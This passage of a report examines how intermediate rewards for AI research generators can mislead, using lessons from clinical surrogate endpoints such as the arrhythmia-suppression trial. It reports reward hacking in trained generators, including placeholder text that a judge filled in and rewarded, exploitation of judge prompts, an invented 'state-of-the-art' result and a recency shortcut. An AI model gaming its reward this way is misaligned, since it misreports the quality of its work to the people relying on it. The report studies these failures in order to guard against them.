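# Designing intermediate rewards for AI research generators: lessons from surrogate endpoints

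## What are intermediate rewards, and what do surrogate endpoints have to do with them?

An intermediate reward is a score used to train or steer an AI system before anyone knows the outcome that the score stands in for. In this report, the systems are research generators, which are models that propose hypotheses, methods or research ideas. Their designers care about a final outcome, such as an effect that other laboratories can replicate, a method that works at full scale or a benefit to patients. Because final outcomes come late and are expensive to obtain, designers compute the reward from a proxy. A proxy can be any earlier or cheaper measurement, such as a judge's opinion of the idea, a forecast of its citations or the result of a small experiment.

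Clinical researchers have also used proxies for decades. They call them surrogate endpoints and have a long record of how they succeed and fail. The classic example of failure comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed the drugs would save lives. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) estimates that, as a result, doctors prescribed them off-label to hundreds of thousands of patients a year.

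The trial's investigators tested the inference directly. They gave patients encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, kept the patients whose extra beats the drug could suppress, and then assigned those patients at random to the active drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already responded on the surrogate. The investigators stopped encainide and flecainide early because too many patients on them were dying. After a mean follow-up of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. That is 8.3% against 3.5%. (DeMets and colleagues write that the drugs tripled the death rate; the final counts give a factor of about 2.4.)

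Arrhythmia caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of the deaths on placebo, so drugs that calmed the heart rhythm on the monitor also led to more fatal rhythms. The milder events that the investigators tracked would not have revealed this harm, because fainting, heart failure, angina and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups.

The doctors who prescribed based on heart rhythm were all making the same mistake, so more prescriptions could not average it out. A research generator trained on a bad proxy faces the same systematic misdirection. Every idea chosen with that proxy shares the same error, so testing more ideas does not cancel it.

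### What a surrogate has to do

The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016) is a glossary shared by the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health. It defines a surrogate endpoint as one that a clinical trial uses in place of a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. The direct measure is the final outcome. In the arrhythmia trial, the surrogate was the extra heartbeats and the final outcome was death.

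DeMets and colleagues set two requirements for a valid surrogate. It must correlate strongly with the final outcome, and a treatment's effect on it must fully capture the treatment's net effect on the final outcome. People tend to check only the correlation and assume that the second requirement holds.

In a talk summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), Thomas Fleming, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, gave a good example of a surrogate endpoint failing badly. Patients with end-stage kidney disease tend to have a low hematocrit, the share of blood that consists of red cells. A trial compared the standard dose of a drug that raises hematocrit with a dose high enough to bring it to normal. Among the trial's patients, a hematocrit ten points higher went with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised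 hematocrit by nearly ten points on average, which suggested there would be at least 25% fewer deaths, but deaths rose by 30%. The correlation across patients was real, but it did not predict the effect of raising hematocrit with a drug.

### How reward trains a research generator

Most research generators are large language models, which write by sampling from a probability distribution over possible texts. Training by reward changes that distribution so that high-scoring ideas become more likely. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, went about it like this:

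1. They took about 35,000 computer science papers, extracted the research goal and the idea from each, and labelled each paper with one of five classes of citations per year, from very low to very high.
2. They trained a model to predict the class from the goal and the idea alone. Such a model is a reward model: its prediction serves as the reward.
3. They gave the generator a research goal and had it write four ideas.
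4. The reward model predicted a citation class for each idea, which they converted to a score from 0 to 5.
5. They updated the generator so that ideas scoring above the group's average became more likely and ideas below it less likely. Then they repeated the loop with other goals.

Suppose the four predictions are medium, medium, high and very low. The scores are 2.5, 2.5, 3.75 and 0, with a mean of about 2.19 and a standard deviation of about 1.36. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.23, 0.23, 1.15 and −1.61. These numbers set the direction and strength of the push on each idea, so the push against the worst idea is stronger than the push towards the best one.

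Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, based rewards on comparisons instead of scores. Their generator read a seed paper and wrote eight follow-up ideas. A judge model they had trained to predict which of two papers has more citations then compared every pair of ideas, 28 pairs in all. Each idea's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won, so the average reward across the eight ideas is always one half, however good or bad they are.

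Both rewards are forms of judged promise, a score that a person or model gives an idea before anyone has carried it out.

Left alone, this loop can drag a model towards strange text that happens to score well. Designers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. They measure the movement with the KL divergence, which is zero when the new model's output distribution matches the original's and grows as the two separate. The new model $\mu$ should then maximise

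$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}[r(x)] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the original model, $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The exact solution, which Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, take as their starting point, is

$$\mu(x) \propto \pi(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda}.$$

So if one idea scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by $e^{1/\lambda}$, which is about 2.7 when $\lambda = 1$ and about 148 when $\lambda = 0.2$. A smaller $\lambda$ means more optimisation pressure towards high proxy scores.

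The same formula shows how a decent proxy can fail. Dandapanthula and colleagues point out that a judge can agree with the true reward on typical outputs and still overrate a few rare ones, on which training then concentrates. Suppose one idea in a thousand has a flaw that earns it an extra point from the judge, and all other ideas score the same. At $\lambda = 1$, the flawed ideas grow to about 0.3% of the output, which nobody would notice. With the same judge, they make up 13% at $\lambda = 0.2$ and 96% at $\lambda = 0.1$. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern over the course of training, where high proxy reward goes with real quality early on but superficial correlates of quality dominate the score later.

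Tong and colleagues set the penalty weight to 0.001, and Kale and colleagues set it to 0.01. Weights that small would by themselves permit almost any distortion. In practice, short training with small steps probably limits the distortion. Tong and colleagues, for instance, made a single pass over 4,000 seed papers.

Drug companies also screen compounds against surrogates, but a training loop repeats this screening thousands of times, and each round starts from what scored well in the last. We should therefore expect a research generator to find a proxy's weak spots faster than drug development does.

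### Four ways a surrogate fails

*Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) sorts the failures of surrogates into four kinds. AI researchers have begun to notice the paper, and *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) cites it alongside work on reward hacking. The medical cases below come from Fleming's talk unless another source is named, and the research examples are analogues of those cases.

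**The surrogate is not on the causal path.** Pregnant women with HIV who have a low count of CD4 cells (a type of immune cell) are more likely to pass the virus to their babies. Doctors could raise the count late in pregnancy with the drug interleukin-2, but according to Fleming this has no effect on transmission, because a low count indicates the risk but does not cause it.

For example, a research generator could be trained with a reward model that predicts citations. Well-cited papers tend to have confident phrasing and fashionable topics, so the reward model can score well by relying on those cues. Kale and colleagues raise this worry about the judge that Tong and colleagues built. A generator trained on such a reward can learn to use confident phrasing and choose fashionable topics without its ideas becoming more likely to be true.

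Tong and colleagues partly addressed this by testing their judge on pairs of papers on closely similar topics, and on pairs linked to the same academic. Training still improved its accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the judge probably relies on more than the topic. But people wrote these papers without the judge in mind. The CD4 count also predicted transmission very well until someone set out to raise it, so these tests don't show that the judge would stay accurate on papers written to score well.

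**The treatment acts on only one of several paths.** Vancomycin-resistant enterococci are bacteria that can live in the gut and cause dangerous bloodstream infections. A trial that counts these infections needs more than 1,000 patients, so researchers were interested in smaller trials whose endpoint is whether a drug clears the bacteria from the gut. Fleming objected that the bacteria also live elsewhere, such as on the skin. A drug could clear the gut and look like a success without affecting the other sources of infection.

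A designer might score ideas for training AI models by trying each one briefly on a small model and measuring how fast the model learns. A method's success at full scale depends on early learning speed, but also on whether training stays stable for months and whether the method runs efficiently on thousands of chips. A generator that learns to propose methods with faster early learning has improved only the first of these, so the gain is real but much smaller at full scale than in the short runs.

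**A treatment can help without changing the surrogate.** A good treatment then looks useless. Children with chronic granulomatous disease have a weakened immune system and get serious infections. Researchers considered testing gamma-interferon by its effect on bacterial killing, because a trial that measured infections meant giving half the children placebo injections three times a week. They ran the longer trial anyway. The drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no measurable effect on bacterial killing, so the researchers would have dropped it if they had relied on the surrogate.

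The research version is an idea that is valuable in a way the proxy doesn't measure. One example is a dull-sounding proposal for a better measuring instrument, which few people cite at first but whole fields depend on ten years later. Tong and colleagues concede that citations miss such late-blooming papers. A false negative also does more damage in training than in a drug trial, because the trial loses only one drug, while a training update makes the generator less likely to propose anything similar again. The mistake then goes unnoticed, since nobody carries out an idea that the generator never proposes.

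**The treatment has effects unrelated to the disease.** Fleming puts the arrhythmia drugs in this category. They suppressed the extra heartbeats as intended, but they also had another effect that killed people. This classification is somewhat uncertain, because the trial's investigators wrote that the mechanism behind the deaths was unknown, and several kinds of failure can operate at once.

Suppose a generator proposes a new way to sharpen medical scans before a program looks for tumours in them. Accuracy on the benchmark goes up for the reason stated in the proposal, which is that tumours have clearer edges. The sharpening also erases faint shadows in scans from older machines, but the benchmark has no such scans. In hospitals that still use those machines, the program misses more tumours than before. This harm is an off-pathway effect, meaning that it changes the final outcome without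 showing in the proxy. The term also covers anything that raises the proxy without improving the final outcome, such as the fashionable phrasing above.

### Choosing the final outcome

A trial of a heart drug has an obvious final outcome, but research has at least four candidates. An idea can be true. Its result can replicate, meaning that other people find it again in new data. The idea can work at full scale, outside the small experiment that first supported it. Other people can also use it, which citations roughly measure.

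Research often succeeds by one of these standards and fails by another. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), published in *Nature*, covers attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 peer-reviewed papers in 54 journals. The replications gave a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 of the claims, or 55%. The effects were also smaller, with a median correlation of 0.10 in the replications compared with 0.25 in the original studies. So an effect can replicate and still be too small to be of much use at full scale. A method can also be popular because it is easy to install, and a true result can go unread.

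Even "replication" is too vague to serve as a final outcome. Thirteen methods of judging whether a replication had succeeded gave success rates from 29% to 75% when applied to the same project. The project is part of a larger programme called SCORE. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) lists replicability as one dimension of credibility in that programme, alongside reproducibility (the same analysis of the same data gives the same answer) and robustness (other reasonable analyses of the same data agree). A designer who wants "credible" findings has to specify which of these they mean and how to test for it.

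The designer has to choose an outcome before validating any proxy, because a proxy is valid only for a particular outcome. DeMets, in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, notes that a surrogate may correlate with one clinical endpoint and not with others. Fleming described a pooled analysis of 50 trials of early cholesterol-lowering treatments, which cut LDL cholesterol by 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell, but deaths from other causes rose, and overall survival did not change. In those trials, lower cholesterol was a good sign of fewer coronary deaths but not of better survival. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* states the general condition that a surrogate is a useful concept only once one has specified the clinical endpoint, the class of intervention and the population.

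The choice of final outcome can decide what counts as a failure. A generator that drifts towards fashionable topics has failed if the final outcome is truth, but if it is use by others, the drift may be what the reward was meant to produce, since fashionable work may be used more. A designer who doesn't choose a final outcome in advance will nearly always find some outcome that the proxy correlates with, and can then claim that the proxy works.

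Final outcomes can be imperfect measurements too. After Fleming's talk, John Wagner pointed out to him that a questionnaire can record how depressed patients feel and still miss a treatment's effect on blood pressure or on suicide. Fleming agreed that any primary endpoint can miss something that matters to patients. He recommended choosing the most relevant and comprehensive endpoint available and adding only a few secondary ones, because a long list encourages people to search for favorable results. The same approach seems right for research generators. For empirical claims, the primary outcome might be replication by a stated test, with the size of the replicated effect as a secondary outcome. For new methods, the primary outcome would more naturally be performance at full scale.

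### Five safeguards

The medical record suggests five precautions for anyone who trains a research generator on early signals:

- Validate each proxy separately for each hypothesis class, a group of ideas that should work through the same kind of mechanism, much as Fleming said that ideally he would "validate each biomarker for classes of agents".
- Follow an audit sample of ideas all the way to the final outcome, as the arrhythmia trial did with deaths, to check whether the proxy still predicts it.
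- Look for off-pathway effects and make the reward pay a price for them.
- Limit optimisation pressure, because a proxy that is accurate on ordinary ideas can fail on the unusual ones that hard training seeks out.
- Use delayed correction: when a final outcome arrives, revise the reward or the predictor behind it, as drug regulators require confirmatory trials after they approve a drug early on a surrogate.

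## What early signals reward research generators today, and do they predict results?

Training a research generator takes thousands of scored ideas, and carrying out one idea is expensive. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid researchers $20 an hour to carry out ideas, plus a $600 bonus per idea, and each idea took about 103 hours. Tong and colleagues' generator produced about 32,000 ideas in one training run, eight for each of 4,000 seed papers. At the same cost per idea, carrying out all of them would have cost about $85 million.

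Designers therefore score ideas before anyone tries them. The quickest signal is an idea's distance from existing papers, which a program can compute in seconds. Citation counts are the slowest signal because they take years to build up, so designers predict them instead of waiting.

### Distance from existing papers

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) includes a reward for ideas that differ from the literature. For each research question, the generator writes eight ideas and a program searches online for four related papers. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects point in similar directions. The program then computes the cosine similarity between the idea and each paper, which is 1 when the two point the same way and close to 0 when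 they have little in common. If $\bar{S}$ is the average similarity to the four papers, the idea's novelty is

$$N = 10\,(1 - \bar{S}),$$

and the idea earns a reward of 1 if $N$ is above 5 and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an idea's similarities to the four papers are 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.55, so $N$ is 4.5 and the idea earns nothing. If the generator rewrites the idea so that each similarity falls by 0.1, $N$ rises to 5.5 and the idea earns the full reward. The rewrite might contain a new mechanism, or it might describe the old one in unusual vocabulary, which can also change the embedding.

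Training with this reward raised the average novelty score of the generator's ideas from 49.36 to 62.06. In the laboratory's own example, the model had to propose a way to predict the three-dimensional structure of RNA. Before training, it suggested joining a standard predictor to existing energy functions, and after training, a "dual-branch transformer" with a differentiable physics engine. The second idea is more specific and sounds more original, but nobody tested whether either would predict RNA structure well.

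The formula ignores whether an idea would work, so nonsense can earn the reward as easily as a discovery. The laboratory's benchmark also suggests that models need more help with feasibility than with novelty. The highest score for the effectiveness of ideas was 51.36 (GPT-5.2-Pro), but the highest for feasibility was only 22.90 (o3), and this reward does nothing to raise feasibility.

### Model judges and debate

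A designer can also ask a language model whether an idea is good, but the generator gets thousands of attempts to find out what the judge will accept. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) tried more than fifty versions of their judge's instructions, and generators exploited them with ideas that were too long, too vague or irrelevantly specific.

They had already made the judge's task easier by asking it whether an idea matched a paper that conference reviewers had accepted, because language models recognise similarity more reliably than novelty. They collected papers that appeared after the generator's training data ended and extracted the question each paper addressed, without the answer. The generator proposed an answer, and the judge compared it with the paper's, scoring it 1 if the core method matched and 0 otherwise.

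Even this judge sometimes rewarded outputs that contained no idea. Some generators learned to write a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." where the idea should have been. The judge was given the real abstract, so it filled in the missing idea while reasoning, found that its own completion matched the abstract, and awarded the point.

The final version uses three copies of one model. Two analysts break the idea into its technical parts and argue about whether it matches the paper, and an evaluator decides after reading the debate. Salimi and colleagues tested it on 177 examples that seven experts had labelled by majority vote. A single judge had a precision of 0.85, so 15% of the ideas it rewarded were not matches according to the experts. The debate had a precision of 1.00, but its recall was only 0.30, so 70% of the matching ideas received no reward.

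This is a sensible tradeoff if the main worry is gaming, because a generator learns to exploit undeserved rewards. The perfect precision is probably a little overstated, since the team used the same 177 examples to choose between versions of the judge. The bigger drawback is that a good answer also gets no reward if it differs from the one in the accepted paper, and most research questions have more than one good answer.

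Salimi and colleagues tested the trained generator on 30 open questions collected from PhD candidates, and experts scored the anonymised ideas from 1 to 5. On average, the trained model's ideas scored higher than the untrained model's on novelty (3.43 versus 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38 versus 2.93), but lower on feasibility (3.13 versus 3.29). The trained model had an advantage because it wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it rated most novel. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the effectiveness scores are experts' predictions.

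Other designers have built a reward from a panel of biomedical judges or replaced the judge with a small experiment. An experiment is slower, but its result is harder to influence with persuasive writing.

### Predicted citations

Citations at least record something that other researchers did. Tong and colleagues built their citation judge in two steps.

1. They started from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 and formed 720,341 pairs. The two papers in a pair came from the same field and about the same time, and one had significantly more citations than the other.
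2. They trained a judge on these pairs. It read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and named the paper it expected to have more citations. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0.

Without the matching in the first step, a judge could do well by picking the older paper, which has had longer to collect citations, or the paper from the larger field.

Tong and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the judge picked the right paper twice, once with each paper listed first. By this measure, their most accurate judge was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking at 81.6%. It did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. Although it was trained only on citations, it also picked the paper with better peer-review scores in 88.5% of pairs and the one with more online attention in 86.3%.

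So the judge learned something that citations, review scores and online attention share. That could be quality, but all three also measure how people receive a paper, and reviewers and readers can like a paper that is wrong.

The evidence is weaker for the generator trained with this judge. For each of 200 seed papers, the trained and untrained generators each proposed a follow-up idea, and three language models voted on which had the higher potential impact. The larger trained generator won 81.5% of the time. As a control, Tong and colleagues trained another generator with the same judge model before that model had learned from the citation pairs, and this generator won 73.0% of the time. If training had no effect, the win rate would be 50%, so 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement came without the citation training. (For seed papers from later in the year, it was 20.5 of 33 points.) The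 generator therefore probably learned mostly how to write ideas that are scored highly by language models, like the ones that voted.

Kale and colleagues wanted the reward to depend on the research goal, so that an idea would score well for solving the problem and not just for being on a popular topic. They divided papers into five classes by citations per year, with boundaries at about 0.3, 5, 15 and 40. Their reward model put 48.0% of test papers in the right class, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. It was within one class of the right one 90.6% of the time. They trained the generator and the reward model on different sets of papers, which makes it harder for the reward model to score ideas by matching them to papers it has memorized.

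Three GPT models evaluated the generator's ideas. Each received a research goal, the idea from a real paper with that goal, and the generated idea, then classified the generated idea as impactful or not relative to the real one. By majority vote, the share of ideas rated impactful rose from 30.66% for the untrained generator to 51.66% for the one trained with a reward. Training the generator only to imitate real ideas gave 26.61%.

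All three judges rated the rewarded generator the best of the three generators, but they disagreed widely about how many of its ideas were impactful. GPT-4.1 rated 81.80% of them impactful, and GPT-5.1 only 19.90%. Because the judges differed so much, the 51.66% figure is very weak evidence of how many of the ideas would have had an impact.

One of the generated ideas that Kale and colleagues print includes an invented result. The goal was to detect when someone holds up a photo or mask to fool a face-recognition system. The trained generator's idea describes an architecture and claims that it achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets" with far fewer labelled examples than usual, but nobody had built the system. The untrained generator's idea for the same goal contains no such claim. One example can't show that the reward caused the invented claim, but a reward model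 that reads only text can't distinguish a real result from an invented one.

Both teams thus used judges to evaluate generators they had trained to score well with a judge. Neither tracked the outcome of any idea, and both list the lack of real-world testing as a limitation.

### Do model judges agree with scientists?

Many of these rewards use a model's judgment in place of an expert's, so the model should at least agree with experts. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, tested whether models agree with experts about novelty. They used submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and kept the papers whose reviewers had given roughly similar novelty scores. They rewrote these as 1,381 short research ideas with novelty grades from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Seven language models then graded 277 of the ideas using the titles and abstracts of related papers.

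The models did badly. Schopf and Färber measured performance with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each grade and then averages over the five grades. A perfect judge would score 100, and GPT-5 did best with 17.2. None of the seven models correctly identified any grade 1 ideas, and they mostly answered 3 or 4. Even the best models were wrong by 0.93 of a grade on average. Based on the distribution of grades in the test set, a judge who always answered 3 would be wrong by only 0.86.

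The models' explanations were much better than their grades. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known. Because of this gap, a designer who checked a judge by reading its explanations would trust it far too much. The models had less information than the reviewers, since they saw only summaries rather than whole papers, and newer models may do better.

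Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, ran a much larger comparison. They contacted the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each preprint, language models read the scientific puzzle and its background, but not the preprint's hypothesis, and proposed their own hypotheses. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings on how novel, feasible and likely to be true each hypothesis was, and whether they would adopt it.

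Bao and colleagues then gave three model judges the same instructions as the scientists. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension, so even the best accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The judges' ratings also bunched together in the upper middle of the scale, much as the novelty grades did in Schopf and Färber's test.

This bunching can harm training because the usual method rescales the scores within each group. Suppose a judge gives four ideas 7.4, 7.4, 7.4 and 7.5. After rescaling, the last idea scores 1.73, the same as if the judge had given 3, 3, 3 and 9. Training pushes the generator toward the last idea equally strongly in both cases, even if the difference of 0.1 was noise.

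Models can learn to predict scientists' ratings of hypotheses. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on these ratings. In biology, it matched a scientist's choice of the more novel hypothesis 69% of the time, and of the hypothesis more likely to be true 67% of the time. For comparison, conference peer reviewers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time.

A reward built this way would predict scientists' opinions, though, and the survey found a bias in them. Scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they considered those hypotheses less novel. A generator trained on this reward would drift towards what scientists already believe.

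### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

All of this assumes that experts can recognise a good idea. Si and colleagues tested that assumption. In an earlier study, experts had scored research ideas about prompting language models, some from human researchers and others from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts preferred the AI's ideas.

Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic they had chosen. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea, without knowing which. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the results from 1 to 10.

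| Score | AI ideas, before → after | AI correlation | Human ideas, before → after | Human correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.02 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −0.32 | 4.40 → 4.48 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.17 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −0.09 | 4.60 → 3.97 | 0.16 |

The AI ideas scored 0.79 points higher overall than the human ideas before anyone carried them out, and 0.56 points lower afterwards. With only 43 projects, the later difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the human ideas may not have been better. But the AI ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores, so the early scores had exaggerated the AI ideas' advantage.

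The correlations matter more for a reward, because they show whether ideas with higher early scores also did better later. Within each group, they mostly did not. For AI ideas, higher excitement scores beforehand went with lower ones afterwards. But these estimates are very imprecise. With 24 ideas, an overall correlation of −0.09 is compatible with values from about −0.48 to 0.32. The early scores might still have modest predictive value, but a designer could not count on it.

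The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the experiments, they often assumed the idea would work. One wrote that "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough" it would make a solid paper. Afterwards, reviewers could see when a method barely beat a simple baseline or took too many resources to run. They also noticed missing comparisons, which hardly any of them had mentioned when reviewing the idea alone.

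Some AI ideas also included unrealistic plans. One relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Another included a study in which native speakers and cultural experts would rate a model's outputs, and a reviewer had called this study a potential major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea replaced the native speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Promising an expensive study is an off-pathway effect, since it raises the score without improving the result. Six AI ideas lost a human evaluation this way, but excluding them did not change the conclusions, so unrealistic plans explain only a small part of the drop.

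Nobody had trained the AI on these reviewers' scores. Training a generator on them would reward whatever made its ideas look better than they were, so the drop would probably be larger.

The study has clear limits. All the ideas concerned prompting, which is easy to test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, and newer models may propose more realistic experiments. The scores after execution are also reviewers' opinions, although they are based on real results, and a skilled researcher might have made an idea work that failed when someone else tried it.

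### Comparing ideas with later papers

An easier way to check generated ideas against reality is to compare them with later papers. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) restricted an idea generator to papers from before June 2023 and checked whether papers similar to its ideas appeared in the following 30 months.

The same model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote 200 ideas on ten topics in AI. For half of them it read a seed paper and retrieved related work, and for the other half it received only the name of the topic. Jiang compared each idea with 27,589 later papers and counted a paper as a match if its embedding was similar enough. Each matching paper received an impact score

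$$h = 0.6\,c + 0.4\,v,$$

where $c$ is its citation count on a scale from 0 to 1 and $v$ is 1 if it appeared at a top conference and 0 if not. An idea's score was the highest $h$ among its matches, or zero if it had none.

Of the ideas based on retrieved papers, 81% matched at least one later paper, compared with 42% of those written without retrieval. Their average score was also higher, at 0.297 compared with 0.119. But a model judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups almost the same overall score (7.44 and 7.40), and it scored the ideas written without retrieval higher for novelty and expected impact.

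Among the 100 retrieval-based ideas, the later score correlated negatively with judged novelty (−0.29) and judged impact (−0.22), and positively with judged feasibility (+0.25). Among the other 100 ideas, no correlation was statistically significant. On this evidence, rewarding a generator for judged novelty would produce fewer ideas that resemble later successful papers.

An idea that resembles no later paper scores zero on *HINDSIGHT*, whether it is nonsense or ten years ahead of its time. The score therefore rewards conformity, which explains some of its negative correlation with novelty. Jiang accepts this in order to measure real research trends, but whether it is bad depends on what one wants from a research generator. A match also has limited value, because if another group publishes the idea within 30 months anyway, the generator has only saved some time.

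There are further reasons for caution. Llama's training data ran until December 2023, six months past the cut-off, so the model may have seen some of the papers it was supposed to predict. One of Jiang's best examples is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, a method for guiding image generators with a picture, which appeared within that period, in August 2023. The gap between the two groups also depends on the similarity required for a match. At a similarity of 0.93, the retrieval-based ideas scored only 1.1 times as high as the others, and at 0.965 they scored 3.8 times as high. The median retrieval-based idea scored 0.403, almost exactly the score of a barely cited paper at a top conference, so for a typical idea the score mostly reflects that something similar was accepted by reviewers.

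*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measured how much help current models needed to arrive at the central idea of each of 87 popular deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. The model being tested writes multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each answer, and a second model with access to the paper picks the answer. If the first model gave that answer a probability $p$, the hint counts as $-\log_2 p$ bits of help, so an answer with a probability of 0.30 counts as 1.74 bits.

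Claude Fable 5.1 did best, needing a median of 69.9 bits of help. Wen and colleagues proved that a model which needs at most $K$ bits on average can produce the idea without help with a probability of at least $2^{-K}$, which for 69.9 bits is about one in $10^{21}$. This is a lower bound, so the real probability could be much higher. The method would also give credit for getting close, unlike the yes-or-no reward of Salimi and colleagues. But it measures whether a model can reach ideas that people published and liked, and a model could improve at this without improving at proposing ideas that work.

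### Forecasting which method will win

Public machine learning leaderboards record how thousands of methods performed. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used these records to train a model to predict experimental results directly. They built 11,488 pairs of methods tested on the same benchmark, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked the model which method had scored higher.

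After training, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 77.1% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. As in the citation study, an answer counted only if it stayed the same when the two methods swapped places. The model was right on 71% of pairs with similar scores and about 85% of pairs with larger gaps, which is consistent with it having learned something about what makes methods work.

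Those benchmarks all involved language. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the trained models mostly scored between 41% and 49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. These scores are hard to interpret because the chance level depends on how a model guesses. Guessing separately for each order would get both orders right on 25% of pairs, while guessing once per pair and keeping the same answer would get 50%. The results therefore show little sign of useful skill outside language benchmarks. The best trained model did better on another group's test set, which covered several domains, scoring 67.5%.

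The leaderboards also leave out most failures, because a method usually appears on one only after its authors have made it work well enough to publish. Most of a research generator's ideas have not been filtered this way. The descriptions contained no results, but they came from finished papers, whose authors had already used experiments to settle details that a raw idea still lacks.

The trained models also learned at least one shortcut. On the easiest pairs, nearly all of them were biased towards the more recent method. One version's answers began to include the justification that a method was newer, even when the descriptions contained no dates. Newer methods are often better, so this shortcut works on old leaderboards, but it doesn't help choose between two ideas that a generator proposed at the same time.

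Forecasting still has the best evidence of any early signal here, because its labels are experimental results. Mule and colleagues suggest using it to shortlist ideas or to reward a generator, but they have not yet tested how well it works for either purpose.

| Signal | Delay before a new idea gets a score | Cost | Evidence that it predicts results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from retrieved papers | Seconds | A search and a few embeddings | None; nobody tested the ideas |
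| Single model judge | Seconds | One model call | Correlations with scientists' ratings of at most 0.35 (Bao and colleagues); negative correlation between judged novelty and later matches (Jiang) |
| Debate about a match with an accepted paper | Minutes, but only for questions that an accepted paper has answered | Several model calls | Precision 1.00 and recall 0.30 in detecting matches (Salimi and colleagues); ideas not carried out |
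| Predicted citations | Seconds, after training on years of citations | One or more model calls | Right on 82.7% of pairs of published papers (Tong and colleagues) and 48.0% of papers in five classes (Kale and colleagues); generated ideas not carried out |
| Forecast of the better method | Seconds, after training on past leaderboards | Two model calls per pair | Right on 77.1% of pairs from language benchmarks, but under 50% in other areas (Mule and colleagues) |
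| Expert's score for the idea | However long an expert takes to read it | Expert time | Correlations from −0.32 to 0.21 with scores after execution (Si and colleagues) |
| Expert's score after execution | Up to three months | About 103 hours of work and $2,700 in pay | Based on real results, but from a single attempt and still an opinion |

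## How can a proxy be validated for each class of hypotheses?

The model that Mule and colleagues trained to forecast experiments did well on language benchmarks but showed little sign of skill in other areas. A designer who tested it only on language and then used it to reward ideas about molecules would be relying on a proxy that doesn't work there. Designers can avoid this by validating each proxy separately for each hypothesis class.

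Statisticians have been working out how to validate surrogate endpoints in drug trials since the late 1980s, and most of their methods carry over to research ideas.

### Prentice's criterion

A surrogate can correlate strongly with the final outcome and still mislead, as hematocrit did in the kidney trial. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe as the first formal statistical approach to evaluating surrogates. Its key condition is that the outcome must be independent of the treatment once we know the surrogate:

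$$P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S),$$

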